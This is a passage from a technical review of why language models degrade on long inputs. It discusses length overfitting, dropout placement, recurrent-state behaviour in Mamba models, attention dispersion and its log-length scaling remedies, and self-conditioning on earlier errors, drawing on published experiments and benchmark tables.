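Overfitting to length predicts this result, but strain does not explain it. The early and late versions of a model perform the same calculations on the same test inputs and differ only in how much they have been trained on short texts. The strain hypothesis gives no reason why more of that training should make strain build up sooner.

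An and colleagues found that their model with a training length of 2,048 tokens kept getting better at the rare, long distances within that length as training continued. Together with the previous result, this suggests that more training at short lengths helps within the training length but harms performance beyond it.

These models were small and did not use RoPE. Some of their attention heads had an ALiBi-style distance penalty and the others had no position signal. The team plotted the best of three training runs in each setting to show that even the best run with weight decay deteriorated badly.

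Something similar happens in large models that have already trained on long texts. *Apertus 1.5* reports that the two Apertus models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, learned to handle inputs of 262,144 tokens. They then had instruction training on more than 150 billion tokens, in sequences of 16,384. This damaged their ability to find information in long inputs, and the team had to add a separate stage of instruction training on long texts. The shorter sequences may not be the only reason, because instruction data also differs from ordinary documents in content.

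### Passing a test at 64 times the training length

Vasylenko and colleagues then tried to prevent the overfitting with dropout. During training only, dropout sets each value in a list to zero with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p, which preserves the average. The model can't rely too much on any one value because that value may be missing.

Developers normally apply dropout just before a normalisation step, which divides all the values by their typical size. Dropout increases that typical size, so the normalisation step divides by a larger number in training than it does in use. As a result, the average signal that reaches the next layer in training is only

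(1 + κ · p / (1 − p))^(−1/2)

times what it is in use, where κ compares the average square of the values exposed to dropout with that of all the values entering the normalisation step. With p = 0.3 and κ = 1, the factor is 0.84. The mismatch is itself a distribution shift, since the later layers train on weaker signals than they receive afterwards. Applying dropout after normalisation removes this difference in the average. The team also designed a variant called VPAD (variance-preserving affine dropout) that keeps the spread of the values the same as well.

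They tested these methods on SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, starting from a version with a training length of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on another billion tokens at the same length, so it was never trained on longer texts. The table shows scores on a simple needle test and on RULER, with p = 0.3 wherever dropout was used.

| Further training | Needle, 4K | Needle, 8K | Needle, 256K | RULER, 4K | RULER, 8K | RULER, 32K |
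|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 83.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weight decay, no dropout | 100 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 100 | 82 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| VPAD | 100 | 100 | 99 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

With dropout after normalisation, a model trained on inputs of no more than about 4,000 tokens found the hidden fact every time in inputs of 256,000. An unfamiliar length therefore doesn't have to cause failure. Processing 256,000 tokens doesn't have to interfere with finding a fact either, so any accumulated strain can have done only limited harm on this task.

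The result is less surprising than it sounds, though, because the team had changed the model's RoPE layers to attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens, which kept distances in those layers within the range seen in training. The remaining layers attend to the whole text but have no position signal. The total length of the text was still new, as was the number of tokens competing for attention in those remaining layers.

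The top row of the table shows the model with the same sliding windows but no further training. Its performance went from perfect at 4,000 tokens to complete failure at 8,000. Unseen RoPE distances can't have caused this. One possible cause is that, in the windowed layers, tokens past the 4,096th can no longer attend to the first tokens of the text. Attention heads often use those first tokens as a sink, and the model had never been trained without access to them.

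A simple needle test is also much easier than most work with long documents. The two best models' RULER scores still fell by about two thirds between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. Dropout lowered their scores by 6 to 9 points at 4,000 tokens and slightly reduced their average on standard short tasks.

Part of the remaining decline may come from attention dispersion. Vasylenko and colleagues also trained SmolLM3 on sequences of 8,000 tokens and tested it on a task that requires learning from worked examples in the prompt. When they combined VPAD with a method that sharpens attention as inputs get longer, the model's score rose from 62.5 at 8,000 tokens to 76.6 at 256,000, and was still 76.2 at 512,000. Without the sharpening, it scored 68.0 at 512,000.

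The standard version of SmolLM3, which had another 100 billion tokens of training, scored higher within its longer training length, reaching 78.2 at 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 its score fell to 4.6. YaRN raised the 128,000-token score to 83.3, but even with YaRN the score dropped to 57.4 at 512,000. So training on long texts gave higher scores over a limited range of lengths, while preventing overfitting to length gave lower scores that held up on much longer inputs.

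Longer prompts in this task contain more examples, which make the task easier and could hide some harm from the extra processing. Even so, a model that does better after 256,000 tokens than after 8,000 shows no sign of general fatigue.

### Comparing one model with the next

Newer models usually handle long inputs better than older ones, but the figures collected in *Olmo 3* show that this improvement can't reliably be credited to more training on long texts. The budgets below are the ones the report gives for each model family, and the scores are for models of similar size before instruction training.

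| Model | Long-context training tokens | RULER at 4,000 | RULER at 65,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 800 billion | 95.6 | 86.9 |
| Apertus 8B | 225 billion | 90.5 | 59.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 50 billion | 94.9 | 68.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | under 20 billion | 95.3 | 85.1 |

Nemotron Nano nearly matched Llama with less than a fortieth of the long-context training, and Apertus scored lowest although it had the second-largest amount. The models also differ in data, position settings and pretraining, and Nemotron Nano has a different architecture that combines attention with recurrent layers. Any of these differences could matter more than the amount of long-context training.

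Successive models from one developer are not much easier to compare. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports a RULER score of 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, whereas the two Olmo 3 models scored 68.0 and 79.7. The new model had as much long-context training as the larger Olmo 3 model, but it has recurrent layers in place of some attention layers. The team also removed RoPE for the long-context stage instead of adjusting it. With YaRN and the same architecture and data, the model scored 76.9, so removing RoPE instead of using YaRN accounts for about 8 points.

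Training on short texts can raise long-context scores too. The Apertus team found that both reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) and training on human preferences improved results on long inputs, although neither stage used long documents. They suggest that abilities gained on short inputs carry over to long ones. A model that reasons better will get more questions right at every length, so a higher score at 128,000 tokens may not mean that the model handles long inputs better. Comparing how much each model's score drops between a short and a long version of the same task is more informative.

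A technical fault can look like a difference in ability. When the Apertus team converted their models for testing, the software dropped the RoPE scaling without warning, which caused part of an apparent decline in scores.

Gains in commercial models are the hardest to interpret, because a new release may differ from the last in size, architecture, attention method and reinforcement learning at once, and developers seldom publish how much of the training used long inputs. A better long-context score is therefore compatible with every explanation considered so far.

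### What a controlled comparison needs

A fair test would train several copies of one model from the same checkpoint, on the same number of tokens from the same documents. Only the length of the training sequences and the position numbers would differ. Four copies would be enough to separate the effect of training on high position numbers from the effect of training on long sequences.

| Version | Training sequences | Position numbers | What the model practises |
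|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8,000 tokens | Ordinary | Neither |
| Short with gaps | 8,000 tokens | Spread over 128,000 | Remote positions |
| Long | 128,000 tokens | Ordinary | Both |
| Long, compressed | 128,000 tokens | Squeezed into 8,000 | Long runs |

The experimenter would then test all four on inputs of 128,000 tokens with ordinary position numbers. If unfamiliar positions are the main cause of failure, the short version with gaps should do nearly as well as the long version. If tolerance for long runs matters most, the compressed version should do well and the version with gaps should gain little.

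If the version trained on long texts did better than the one with gaps, that would not prove that tolerance matters, because training on long texts also teaches a model to pick out relevant tokens among many competing ones. To test for that, the experimenter could vary the amount of distracting text while keeping the length fixed. The experimenter would also need to train each version several times and test it on short inputs, to avoid mistaking a general improvement for a better response to length.

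Li and colleagues' comparison of standard training with PoSE comes close to part of this design, since it changes the position numbers and keeps the long texts. But it has no versions trained on short texts, and its results differ between Llama and Qwen. Vasylenko and colleagues kept the training length fixed and changed the dropout. Their results show that long training texts aren't always necessary, but don't measure how much those texts contribute when developers use them.

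## What if something does build up, as in recurrent models?

In an ordinary transformer, strain could exist only in the text or in the stored results for each token. Recurrent models also carry a fixed-size memory, the recurrent state, which every token changes. Something does accumulate in this state, and it contributes to failure on long inputs. But a little training on unfamiliar states removes much of the failure, even though the values in the state end up larger than they did before the training.

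### A memory that every token changes

Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 are the best-known modern recurrent language models. They update their state with each token according to

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

where x_t is the input from the current token, h_(t−1) is the old state and h_t is the new one. A_t determines how much of the old state survives, and B_t determines how the new token enters it. The model then computes its output from the state alone. It also calculates A_t and B_t from the current token, so it can in principle write an important token strongly and let filler pass.

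Unlike a recurrent model, a transformer stores a separate entry for every token and rereads all of them each time it produces a new one. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) draws this contrast between a memory that grows with the input and one that doesn't. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* compares transformers to databases and recurrent models to brains, which keep a fuzzy summary of a long history. However long the text is, a Mamba-2 layer's summary, called its state, takes up only as much space as the stored entries for 128 tokens in a transformer layer of the same width.

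Whether the state keeps growing depends on how much of it carries over from one token to the next. Suppose each token adds 1 to a number in the state, and a fixed share of the old value carries over each time.

| Share that survives each token | Value after 2,048 tokens | Value after 8,192 tokens | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 1,852 | 5,592 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 2,048 | 8,192 | None |

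The first number reaches its limit early in a training sequence of 2,048 tokens. The second is still far below its limit when the sequence ends, so a longer text takes it to values that never occurred in training. RoPE's slow pairs have a similar problem.

Mamba doesn't use position numbers, so longer inputs can't expose it to unfamiliar ones. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compares attention and Mamba layers in models that write text in blocks and were trained at a length of 1,024 tokens. Within that length, both versions found a hidden passkey almost every time. At 2,000 tokens, the attention version found it 12% of the time and the Mamba version 76%. At 16,000 tokens, the scores were 0% and 22%. Unseen positions could explain why attention failed so early, but not why Mamba also declined.

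### How early text affects later predictions

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied this decline in several recurrent architectures. Mamba-2, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, predicts text well up to about that length, but its perplexity rises sharply beyond it. Mamba-1 and gated linear attention also fail beyond their training lengths.

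A model that used only the latest 2,048 tokens would avoid this, because every input would look like a training input. But a recurrent model has no simple way to remove older text from its state. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that the model's handling of recent text is "compromised by having already processed earlier parts of the sequence", which is very close to the accumulated strain hypothesis.

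They measure the influence of early text with a quantity they call effective remembrance:

EffRem_T(t) = d(prediction from tokens 0 to T, prediction from tokens t to T)

The model predicts the next token twice, once from the whole text and once without the first t tokens. The distance d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For example, if the full text gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%, and the shortened text gives each 50%, the distance is 0.2. A distance of 0 means the missing tokens made no difference to the prediction, and 1 is the maximum.

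In ordinary text, words from thousands of tokens ago should hardly affect the next word. But the team found that removing even a small stretch from the beginning of the input greatly changed the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2's predictions at position 8,192. The model was responding to the particular tokens at the start, not to the amount of processing, since the two inputs were almost equally long. This doesn't prove that those tokens caused the failure, though, because a model that has already broken down might respond erratically to any small change.

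The state also changes beyond the training length. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-2, the standard deviation of the numbers in the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. Most of the model's heads remained fairly stable, and a few accounted for the increase. If those few heads kept everything and each token contributed independently, four times as many tokens would double the standard deviation, so the increase is about what one would expect from heads that forget very little.

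Mamba-2 develops this problem during training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained an 85-million-parameter version on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested it at intervals. It began to fail on longer texts only after about 13 billion tokens of training, more than 7.5 times the amount recommended for its size by the Chinchilla scaling laws, a standard guide to efficient training. As with length overfitting in transformers, too much training at short lengths had made the model worse at longer ones.

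### The unexplored states hypothesis

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu explain these results with the unexplored states hypothesis. Every training sequence starts with a state of all zeros and ends after a fixed number of tokens, so the model is trained only on the states that arise in between. With enough training, it overfits to them. Longer texts then produce states that were absent from training, and the model handles them badly.

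If this is right, long training texts aren't necessary. It should be enough to start short training sequences from states like those that long texts produce. The team tried four ways of doing this:

- Random noise: each number in the starting state is an independent draw from a bell curve with the same fixed spread throughout the model.
- Fitted noise: the draws match the mean and spread of the final states in each head during training.
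- State passing: the sequence starts from the state that an unrelated sequence produced. One time in ten, it starts from zeros, so that the model still works without earlier text.
- Truncated backpropagation through time: the team cuts a long text into pieces and starts each piece from the state at the end of the previous one. Corrections to the weights don't flow back from one piece into the one before.

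They applied each method to three published Mamba-2 models for 100 further training steps.

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better | Still fails | Still fails |
| Fitted noise | Much better | Much better | Still fails |
| State passing | Works up to 32,000 tokens | Works up to 32,000 tokens | Works up to 32,000 tokens |
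| Truncated backpropagation | Works up to 32,000 tokens | Works up to 32,000 tokens | Works up to 32,000 tokens |

The results improve as the starting states become more realistic. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suggest that independent noise imitates the states of larger models poorly because those states are more complex, and the numbers in them depend on one another. With 500 training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, the interventions extended the input length models could handle from 2,000 tokens to 128,000.

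State passing still involves some long runs, because the passed states accumulate across sequences. Each sequence has a one-in-ten chance of starting from zeros, so a state passes through an average of ten sequences, or about 20,000 tokens, before it is reset. The model could therefore be learning to handle the effects of long processing, even though it never trains on one long text.

Fitted noise is more informative on this point. Two of the three models improved substantially with it, even though no earlier text produced the starting state and no training run was longer than 2,048 tokens. Those two models needed training on a certain kind of state, and they could get it without processing the text that normally produces that state.

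A model could also keep its perplexity low on long texts by using only the latest 2,048 tokens, so the team tested tasks that require older information. After fine-tuning with fitted noise, the 780-million-parameter model found a five-digit passkey every time in texts of 256,000 tokens. In a copying test, a small model trained from scratch on sequences of 50 to 100 tokens copied 27% of the characters correctly at a length of 300. State passing raised this to 47%, which is still poor for a task that only requires repetition.

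### A larger state without the failure

State passing let the 130-million-parameter model handle long texts well without keeping its state small. The state's norm, a measure of its overall size, was higher at almost all positions than in the original model, and some individual heads also had a larger spread. The size of what accumulates therefore can't be the fault in itself.

But the repair did change how the state develops. In the original model, the spread keeps growing after position 2,048, while in the repaired model it stays fairly steady. Training may therefore have helped both by teaching the model to use states from later in a text and by making those states more like earlier ones. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

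Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, attribute the failure to growth in the state's norm. Assuming a fixed rate of forgetting, they show that the norm settles at a limit, which is very large if almost all of the old state survives each token. They measured norms in the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on two collections of text. The table shows the largest norm in any layer.

| Input length | Mathematical texts | Books |
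|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 131 | 159 |
| 2,000 | 175 | 161 |
| 4,000 | 893 | 166 |
| 8,000 | 1,331 | 876 |
| 16,000 | 1,142 | 1,241 |
| 64,000 | 1,158 | 1,243 |

The state's norm jumps soon after the training length and then levels off, so the state is no larger after 64,000 tokens than after 16,000. If strain depended on the size of the state, it would level off too.

Lu and colleagues adjust how quickly different parts of the state fade, and they report that this improves performance on long inputs without retraining. The result is compatible with the unexplored states hypothesis, because keeping the norm steady also keeps the state closer to those that occurred in training. Like position interpolation, the adjustment returns unfamiliar values to a familiar range, whereas state passing extends that range. The repaired model's larger norm is evidence that growth isn't harmful in itself,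 but growth may still be a sign that the state has become unfamiliar.

### Failure to forget

A fixed-size state also can't hold unlimited information, which suggests another explanation for the failure. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that old tokens interfere with new ones because Mamba-2 hasn't learned to forget.

Each token writes to the state in a direction, and the model retrieves what the token wrote by reading in that direction. If all the directions are at right angles, each reading returns only what that token wrote. But the state of a Mamba-2 head has 128 dimensions, so at most 128 directions can be at right angles to one another. With more tokens than that, a reading also returns parts of what other tokens wrote, and with enough old text, those parts can outweigh what even a recent token wrote.

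Chen and colleagues found heads that retained over 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. They then tried two ways of making the models forget more without further training. The first reduced how much each new token adds to the state and multiplied the share of the state that survives each token by 0.9999, which after 8,192 tokens leaves only 44% of what would otherwise remain. The second subtracted the contributions of all tokens outside a recent window. Both reduced the failure on long texts.

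In a recurrent model, removing the effects of earlier work during a run doesn't help to separate strain from unfamiliarity. Subtracting old contributions also brings the state back towards the states that occurred in training, so both explanations predict the improvement.

Chen and colleagues blame the failure to forget on training sequences that are too short for the size of the state. If a whole training text fits in the state, the model can do well in training without learning what to discard. When they trained a model on 512-token sequences, it forgot old text early in training but retained more and more of it later, so the build-up within a run was partly a result of training. The added retention improved retrieval within 512 tokens and worsened it beyond that length.

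They also found that models with larger states needed longer training sequences to learn to forget. For the 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, their formula gives a minimum of about 60,000 tokens. But Buitrago Ruiz and Gu repaired a published model of that size by changing the starting state and training on sequences of 2,048 tokens. So the minimum seems to apply only when training always starts from a state of zeros.

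The two teams also disagree about the published models' training length. Chen and colleagues give it as 8,000 tokens, and Buitrago Ruiz and Gu give it as 2,048. Gu helped to design Mamba-2, so the lower figure is more likely to be right. If it is, the near-perfect passkey retrieval that Chen and colleagues found up to 8,000 tokens extended well beyond the training length, and the failure they studied began further past that length than they thought.

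In *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the effect of state size. They trained tiny Mamba models to reconstruct drawings from randomly placed patches. Performance collapsed at about four times the largest number of patches used in training, regardless of state size. Longer training sequences postponed the collapse, as Buitrago Ruiz and Gu had found for text. But because the models were tiny and trained on images, the result is only weak evidence about language models with much larger states.

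The same experiment suggests that the number of tokens isn't the main factor. After the patches, the model received query tokens, each prompting it for what the image looked like at one place. Performance declined only at about 16 times the number of queries used in training, compared with four times for patches. Rathjens and colleagues suggest that queries are easier to handle because they add no new information to the state.

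### When the state is too full

These results count against a simple link between state size and failure on long texts, but a fixed-size state does have a limited capacity. Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs*, provide the best evidence that this limit matters in practice. They gave Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model, between 15 and 160 facts and asked it for one of them. Padding kept every input at 1,200 tokens, well within the model's training length of 8,000.

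Accuracy was slightly above 80% with few facts and fell steeply as the number grew. Every input had the same, familiar length, so neither unfamiliar length nor a growing number of tokens could explain the fall. The team then trained two-layer models to retrieve up to 128 facts from inputs of 384 tokens. Larger states helped, but most models still couldn't retrieve all 128, even though they had been trained on exactly this task.

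Remembering more facts is a harder task, so this isn't strictly long-context failure. But long documents usually contain more information, so the same limit could affect them. Ben-Kish and colleagues tested this by splitting long inputs into chunks, processing each from a fresh state, and answering from the chunk that gave the most confident prediction. Scores on LongBench, a collection of realistic tasks, rose by 14 to 51% for four recurrent models. Most of these models had trained on texts at least as long as those in the benchmark, so unfamiliar length probably doesn't explain their lower scores on unsplit inputs.

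The gains on LongBench v2, a harder benchmark, are less impressive than they look. Falcon-Mamba's score rose from 2.8 to 27.7, but the questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25. The original score is so far below chance that the model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

When a recurrent model can't find a fact, its state may still have had room for it. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, gave two Mamba-2 models a name and then a phone book, so the models needed to keep only one number. Accuracy still fell as the phone book got longer. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

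The team traced the problem to the gates, the values that control how strongly each token changes the state. Without the extra word, information about which entry mattered reached the gates only after the layers that should have acted on it. Strengthening the gates for the ten digits of the right number raised accuracy to nearly 100%. The state had enough capacity to hold the number, but the model hadn't written it in strongly enough.

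### How build-up and unfamiliarity combine

Build-up and unfamiliarity together caused the failure that Buitrago Ruiz and Gu repaired. Processing a long text moves the model's state beyond the range covered in training, and the model then handles new text badly because it never learned to use such states. The strain hypothesis is right that earlier work leaves the model in a worse condition. But that condition is worse only because of how the model was trained, since the repaired model processes just as much text and carries a larger state without failing.

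Overflow fits the everyday idea of an overloaded mind better, because it can occur at a familiar length and training can't remove the limit altogether. Yarden and colleagues cite a proof that the length over which a recurrent model can retrieve reliably grows at most in proportion to its state size. But overflow depends on how much information the model has to keep, which may be very little in a long, repetitive text. After further training, Chen and colleagues' 370-million-parameter model retrieved a passkey from 256,000 tokens of repetitive filler with almost perfect accuracy.

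Neither result applies directly to ordinary transformers. Many newer models combine recurrent layers with attention, and Goomba Lab cites one with 560 billion parameters. In these hybrids, the attention layers can retrieve earlier tokens that the recurrent state has lost, but they may also have to process positions that were absent from training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu did not test their interventions on hybrids.

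## Which failures does unfamiliarity not explain?

Models still fail on long inputs after researchers have made the positions familiar. With STRING, for example, both large models remained below RULER's pass mark at 128,000 tokens. Attention dispersion and a model's own earlier errors could explain some of the remaining failures. Marwah and colleagues propose another possible cause, which they call cognitive fatigue.

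### How attention thins out

Suppose that the latest token has n tokens to attend to. One of them is relevant, and its attention score is δ points higher than the others, which all have the same score c. After the softmax, the relevant token's weight is

e^(c + δ) / (e^(c + δ) + (n − 1) · e^c) = e^δ / (e^δ + n − 1)

The score c cancels out, so the relevant token's weight depends only on its lead δ and the number of competitors. Even with a lead of 10, the token gets little weight if there are enough competitors.

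| Tokens (n) | Weight with a lead of 10 | Lead needed for a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.9 |
| 128,000 | 0.15 | 11.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of n − 1, so the lead has to grow with length, but only slowly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* calls this problem "softmax crowding" and treats it as a separate cause from under-trained positions.

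In a real text, competing tokens have different scores, and those that score close to the relevant token matter far more than those that score well below it. Ten tokens that trail by only 2 points reduce the relevant token's weight to 0.42, about as much as 30,000 tokens that trail by 10. A few passages that resemble the relevant one can therefore do more harm than a long stretch of unrelated text. This may be why neutral filler did so little damage in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*.

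*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that dispersion has to happen eventually. A model has a finite vocabulary and its layers are continuous functions, so its internal values, including attention scores, stay within fixed limits however long the text is. One token's score can therefore exceed another's only by a limited amount, and every token's weight falls towards zero as the number of tokens attended to grows. The proof applies to heads that attend to the whole text, but not to heads with a sliding window, because the number of tokens they attend to stops growing.

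The length at which dispersion starts to matter depends on the maximum lead, so the theorem doesn't give a specific length. Veličković and colleagues gave two of Google's Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each attention head. The average gap was 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion one. At 4,000 tokens, a head with a gap of 5.7 can give at most about 7% of its attention to any one token.

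But the widest gap in the smaller model was 14.8, which would let a head put up to 95% of its attention on one token among 128,000. The widest gap in the larger model was 32.7, which could let a head put half its attention on one token among 100 trillion. These are upper limits because they assume that every other token has the lowest score, and most score higher. Still, a model may need only a few sharp heads for retrieval, so the theorem alone doesn't show that dispersion causes failures at the lengths people use.

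Veličković and colleagues also trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. A set has no order, so unfamiliar positions can't have caused this decline. However, when a larger set is drawn from the same range of values, its largest items are usually closer in value, which makes the task harder as well as longer.

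The team then sharpened the attention by lowering the softmax temperature, a number that divides all the scores. Accuracy rose only to 57.7% with 1,024 items and 14.0% with 16,384. Sharpening doesn't help when the wrong item has the highest score, which may explain the small gain.

### Scaling the scores with length

Since the required lead grows with the logarithm of n, one remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows in the same way. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies each score by s · ln(n), where s is a number that each head learns. The relevant token's weight becomes

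n^(sδ) / (n^(sδ) + n − 1)

If s · δ is greater than 1, this weight approaches 1 as the text gets longer. For example, with δ = 10, setting s to 0.145 leaves the weight at 0.96 for 1,000 tokens and raises it from 0.15 to 0.995 for 128,000 tokens.

Nakanishi chose the logarithm after an experiment in which a model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for every number of tokens n from 1 to 1,024, its training length. The multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve, so models benefit from sharper attention as n grows even at lengths they have trained on. The benefit within the training length was small, though, as the method lowered the training loss by about 0.008, which is less than 1% in perplexity.

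The new formula helped much more on longer texts. Models trained with it could retrieve a hidden fact reasonably well at up to about ten times their training length, while the standard model did poorly. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of dispersion, because Nakanishi also raised RoPE's base fiftyfold without further training. That change hurt the standard model's performance even on short texts.

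*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), which had already proposed scaling by log n, reports a similar contrast in translation. Scaling helped significantly when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and then translated longer ones, but it made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had the same range of lengths.

These results suggest that dispersion, though not a form of strain, overlaps with unfamiliarity. A model learns leads that are large enough for the number of competitors in its training texts but too small for a larger number. The unfamiliar variable is then the number of competitors, so making the positions familiar doesn't fix the problem. Consistent with this, *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that Nakanishi's scaling improved retrieval on long inputs with almost every positional encoding tested, and concludes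 that a good positional encoding is necessary but not sufficient. *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a model for tables of data, describes the same problem outside language and cites a theoretical analysis in which scaling by log n is necessary to keep attention sharp.

### Can training raise the lead?

The theorem sets a limit for a model with given weights, but more training can raise δ by changing the weights. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million requires raising δ by only about 7 points, so training could in principle postpone dispersion well past any practical length.

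*FocuSFT* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that ordinary training on long texts teaches a model to focus on the relevant content. During standard fine-tuning on long sequences, five tokens near the start acted as an attention sink and received 30.1% of the attention, while the prompts and tool responses together received 13.5%. According to the paper, a model trained under these conditions never learns to focus sharply, and longer sequences make this worse by adding distractors. But attention heads often attend to the sink when they have nothing to retrieve, so these percentages don't show how much useful attention the model lost.

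In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test more directly whether training can help. They put a one-line bug into a large code repository and showed the model 5 to 10,000 lines of the code around it. In a second task, the model had to find one faulty entry in a bank log of 25 to 500 transactions. The error stayed the same as the surrounding material grew, but the accuracy of Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters dropped sharply.

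Reasoning in writing before answering helped the models on short inputs, but hardly at all on the longest ones. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to dispersion as well. A new token can carry information about the bug only in proportion to its attention to the bug, so if every new token attends to it weakly, writing more of them adds little.

In the proposed remedy, the model processes the text once and stores the keys and values. It then trains for a few steps on short passages from the same text, updating only the weights that produce queries. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score by 12.6 points on parts of LongBench v2 and by 14.1 points on parts of ZeroScrolls, another benchmark of long documents. It also did better than having the model write out its reasoning with the same amount of computation.

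This result also bears on strain, because the text and the stored results stayed the same. With better queries, the model used information it had originally failed to use, so processing the long text can't have destroyed that information. But the gains don't prove that dispersion was the original problem, because training on a text also makes its content and positions more familiar.

### Errors that lead to more errors

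As a model works through a long task, its earlier answers, including the wrong ones, become part of its input. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether wrong answers in the input make further errors more likely. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

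All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

That alone doesn't show that the model got worse as it went on, because even a model with a constant 95% accuracy per turn has less than an even chance of a perfect record after 14 turns. Sinha and colleagues therefore scored each turn separately, counting an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell over the course of the task.

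To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, most models were still less accurate than at the start, so length did some harm. Larger models declined less, and three with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But even for these large models, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history increased, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

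Neither unfamiliar positions nor the amount of processing can explain why a model performs differently after a flawless history than after a faulty one. Both histories have the same number of turns in the same format, so the final question comes at nearly the same position and after nearly the same amount of text. Self-conditioning depends on the history of the run, as strain would, but it works through the content of the text. Correcting the numbers removes the effect without shortening the text. The researchers had inserted the errors, so the model didn't have to make them itself for the effect to occur.

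Unfamiliar input also seems a poor explanation for self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning resembles how a model learns a task from worked examples in its prompt. Language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The model may therefore fail because it continues a very familiar kind of pattern where it shouldn't.

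With their reasoning mode on, Qwen3 models avoided self-conditioning in this test. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations. They also note that the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help the model treat each turn independently. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not eliminate self-conditioning, and asking models to check their earlier totals had mixed results.

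Keeping only the most recent turns in the window also helped Gemma 3 12B continue for longer, since the task requires only the latest total. This is weaker evidence than the corrected histories, because deleting old turns removes errors, distant positions and competing tokens at once.

Reasoning also allowed models to do far more work within one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words' values a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. Among the leading reasoning models of mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5 never corrected itself, it must have made at most about one error per 10,000 steps. Any general strain from continued work must have been very slight on this task.

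The task is artificial, so it doesn't show how often self-conditioning matters in practice. Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from three benchmarks for agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. The software agent that prompted Hong's work at Chroma, which kept repeating the same mistake, would fit this description. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know how to do better. It is hard to distinguish this from self-conditioning without a version of the run with the earlier steps corrected.

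### The Fatigue Index

Marwah and colleagues measure cognitive fatigue at intervals while a model writes, with a Fatigue Index from 0 to 1:

index = 0.40 · attention penalty + 0.35 · entropy penalty + 0.25 · drift penalty

Each penalty also runs from 0 to 1:

- The attention penalty is 1 minus the share of last-layer attention that goes to the first 64 tokens of the prompt.
- The entropy penalty depends on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is zero between 3.8 and 5.0 and increases on either side.
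- The drift penalty is the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the last token of the prompt, divided by a fixed cap.

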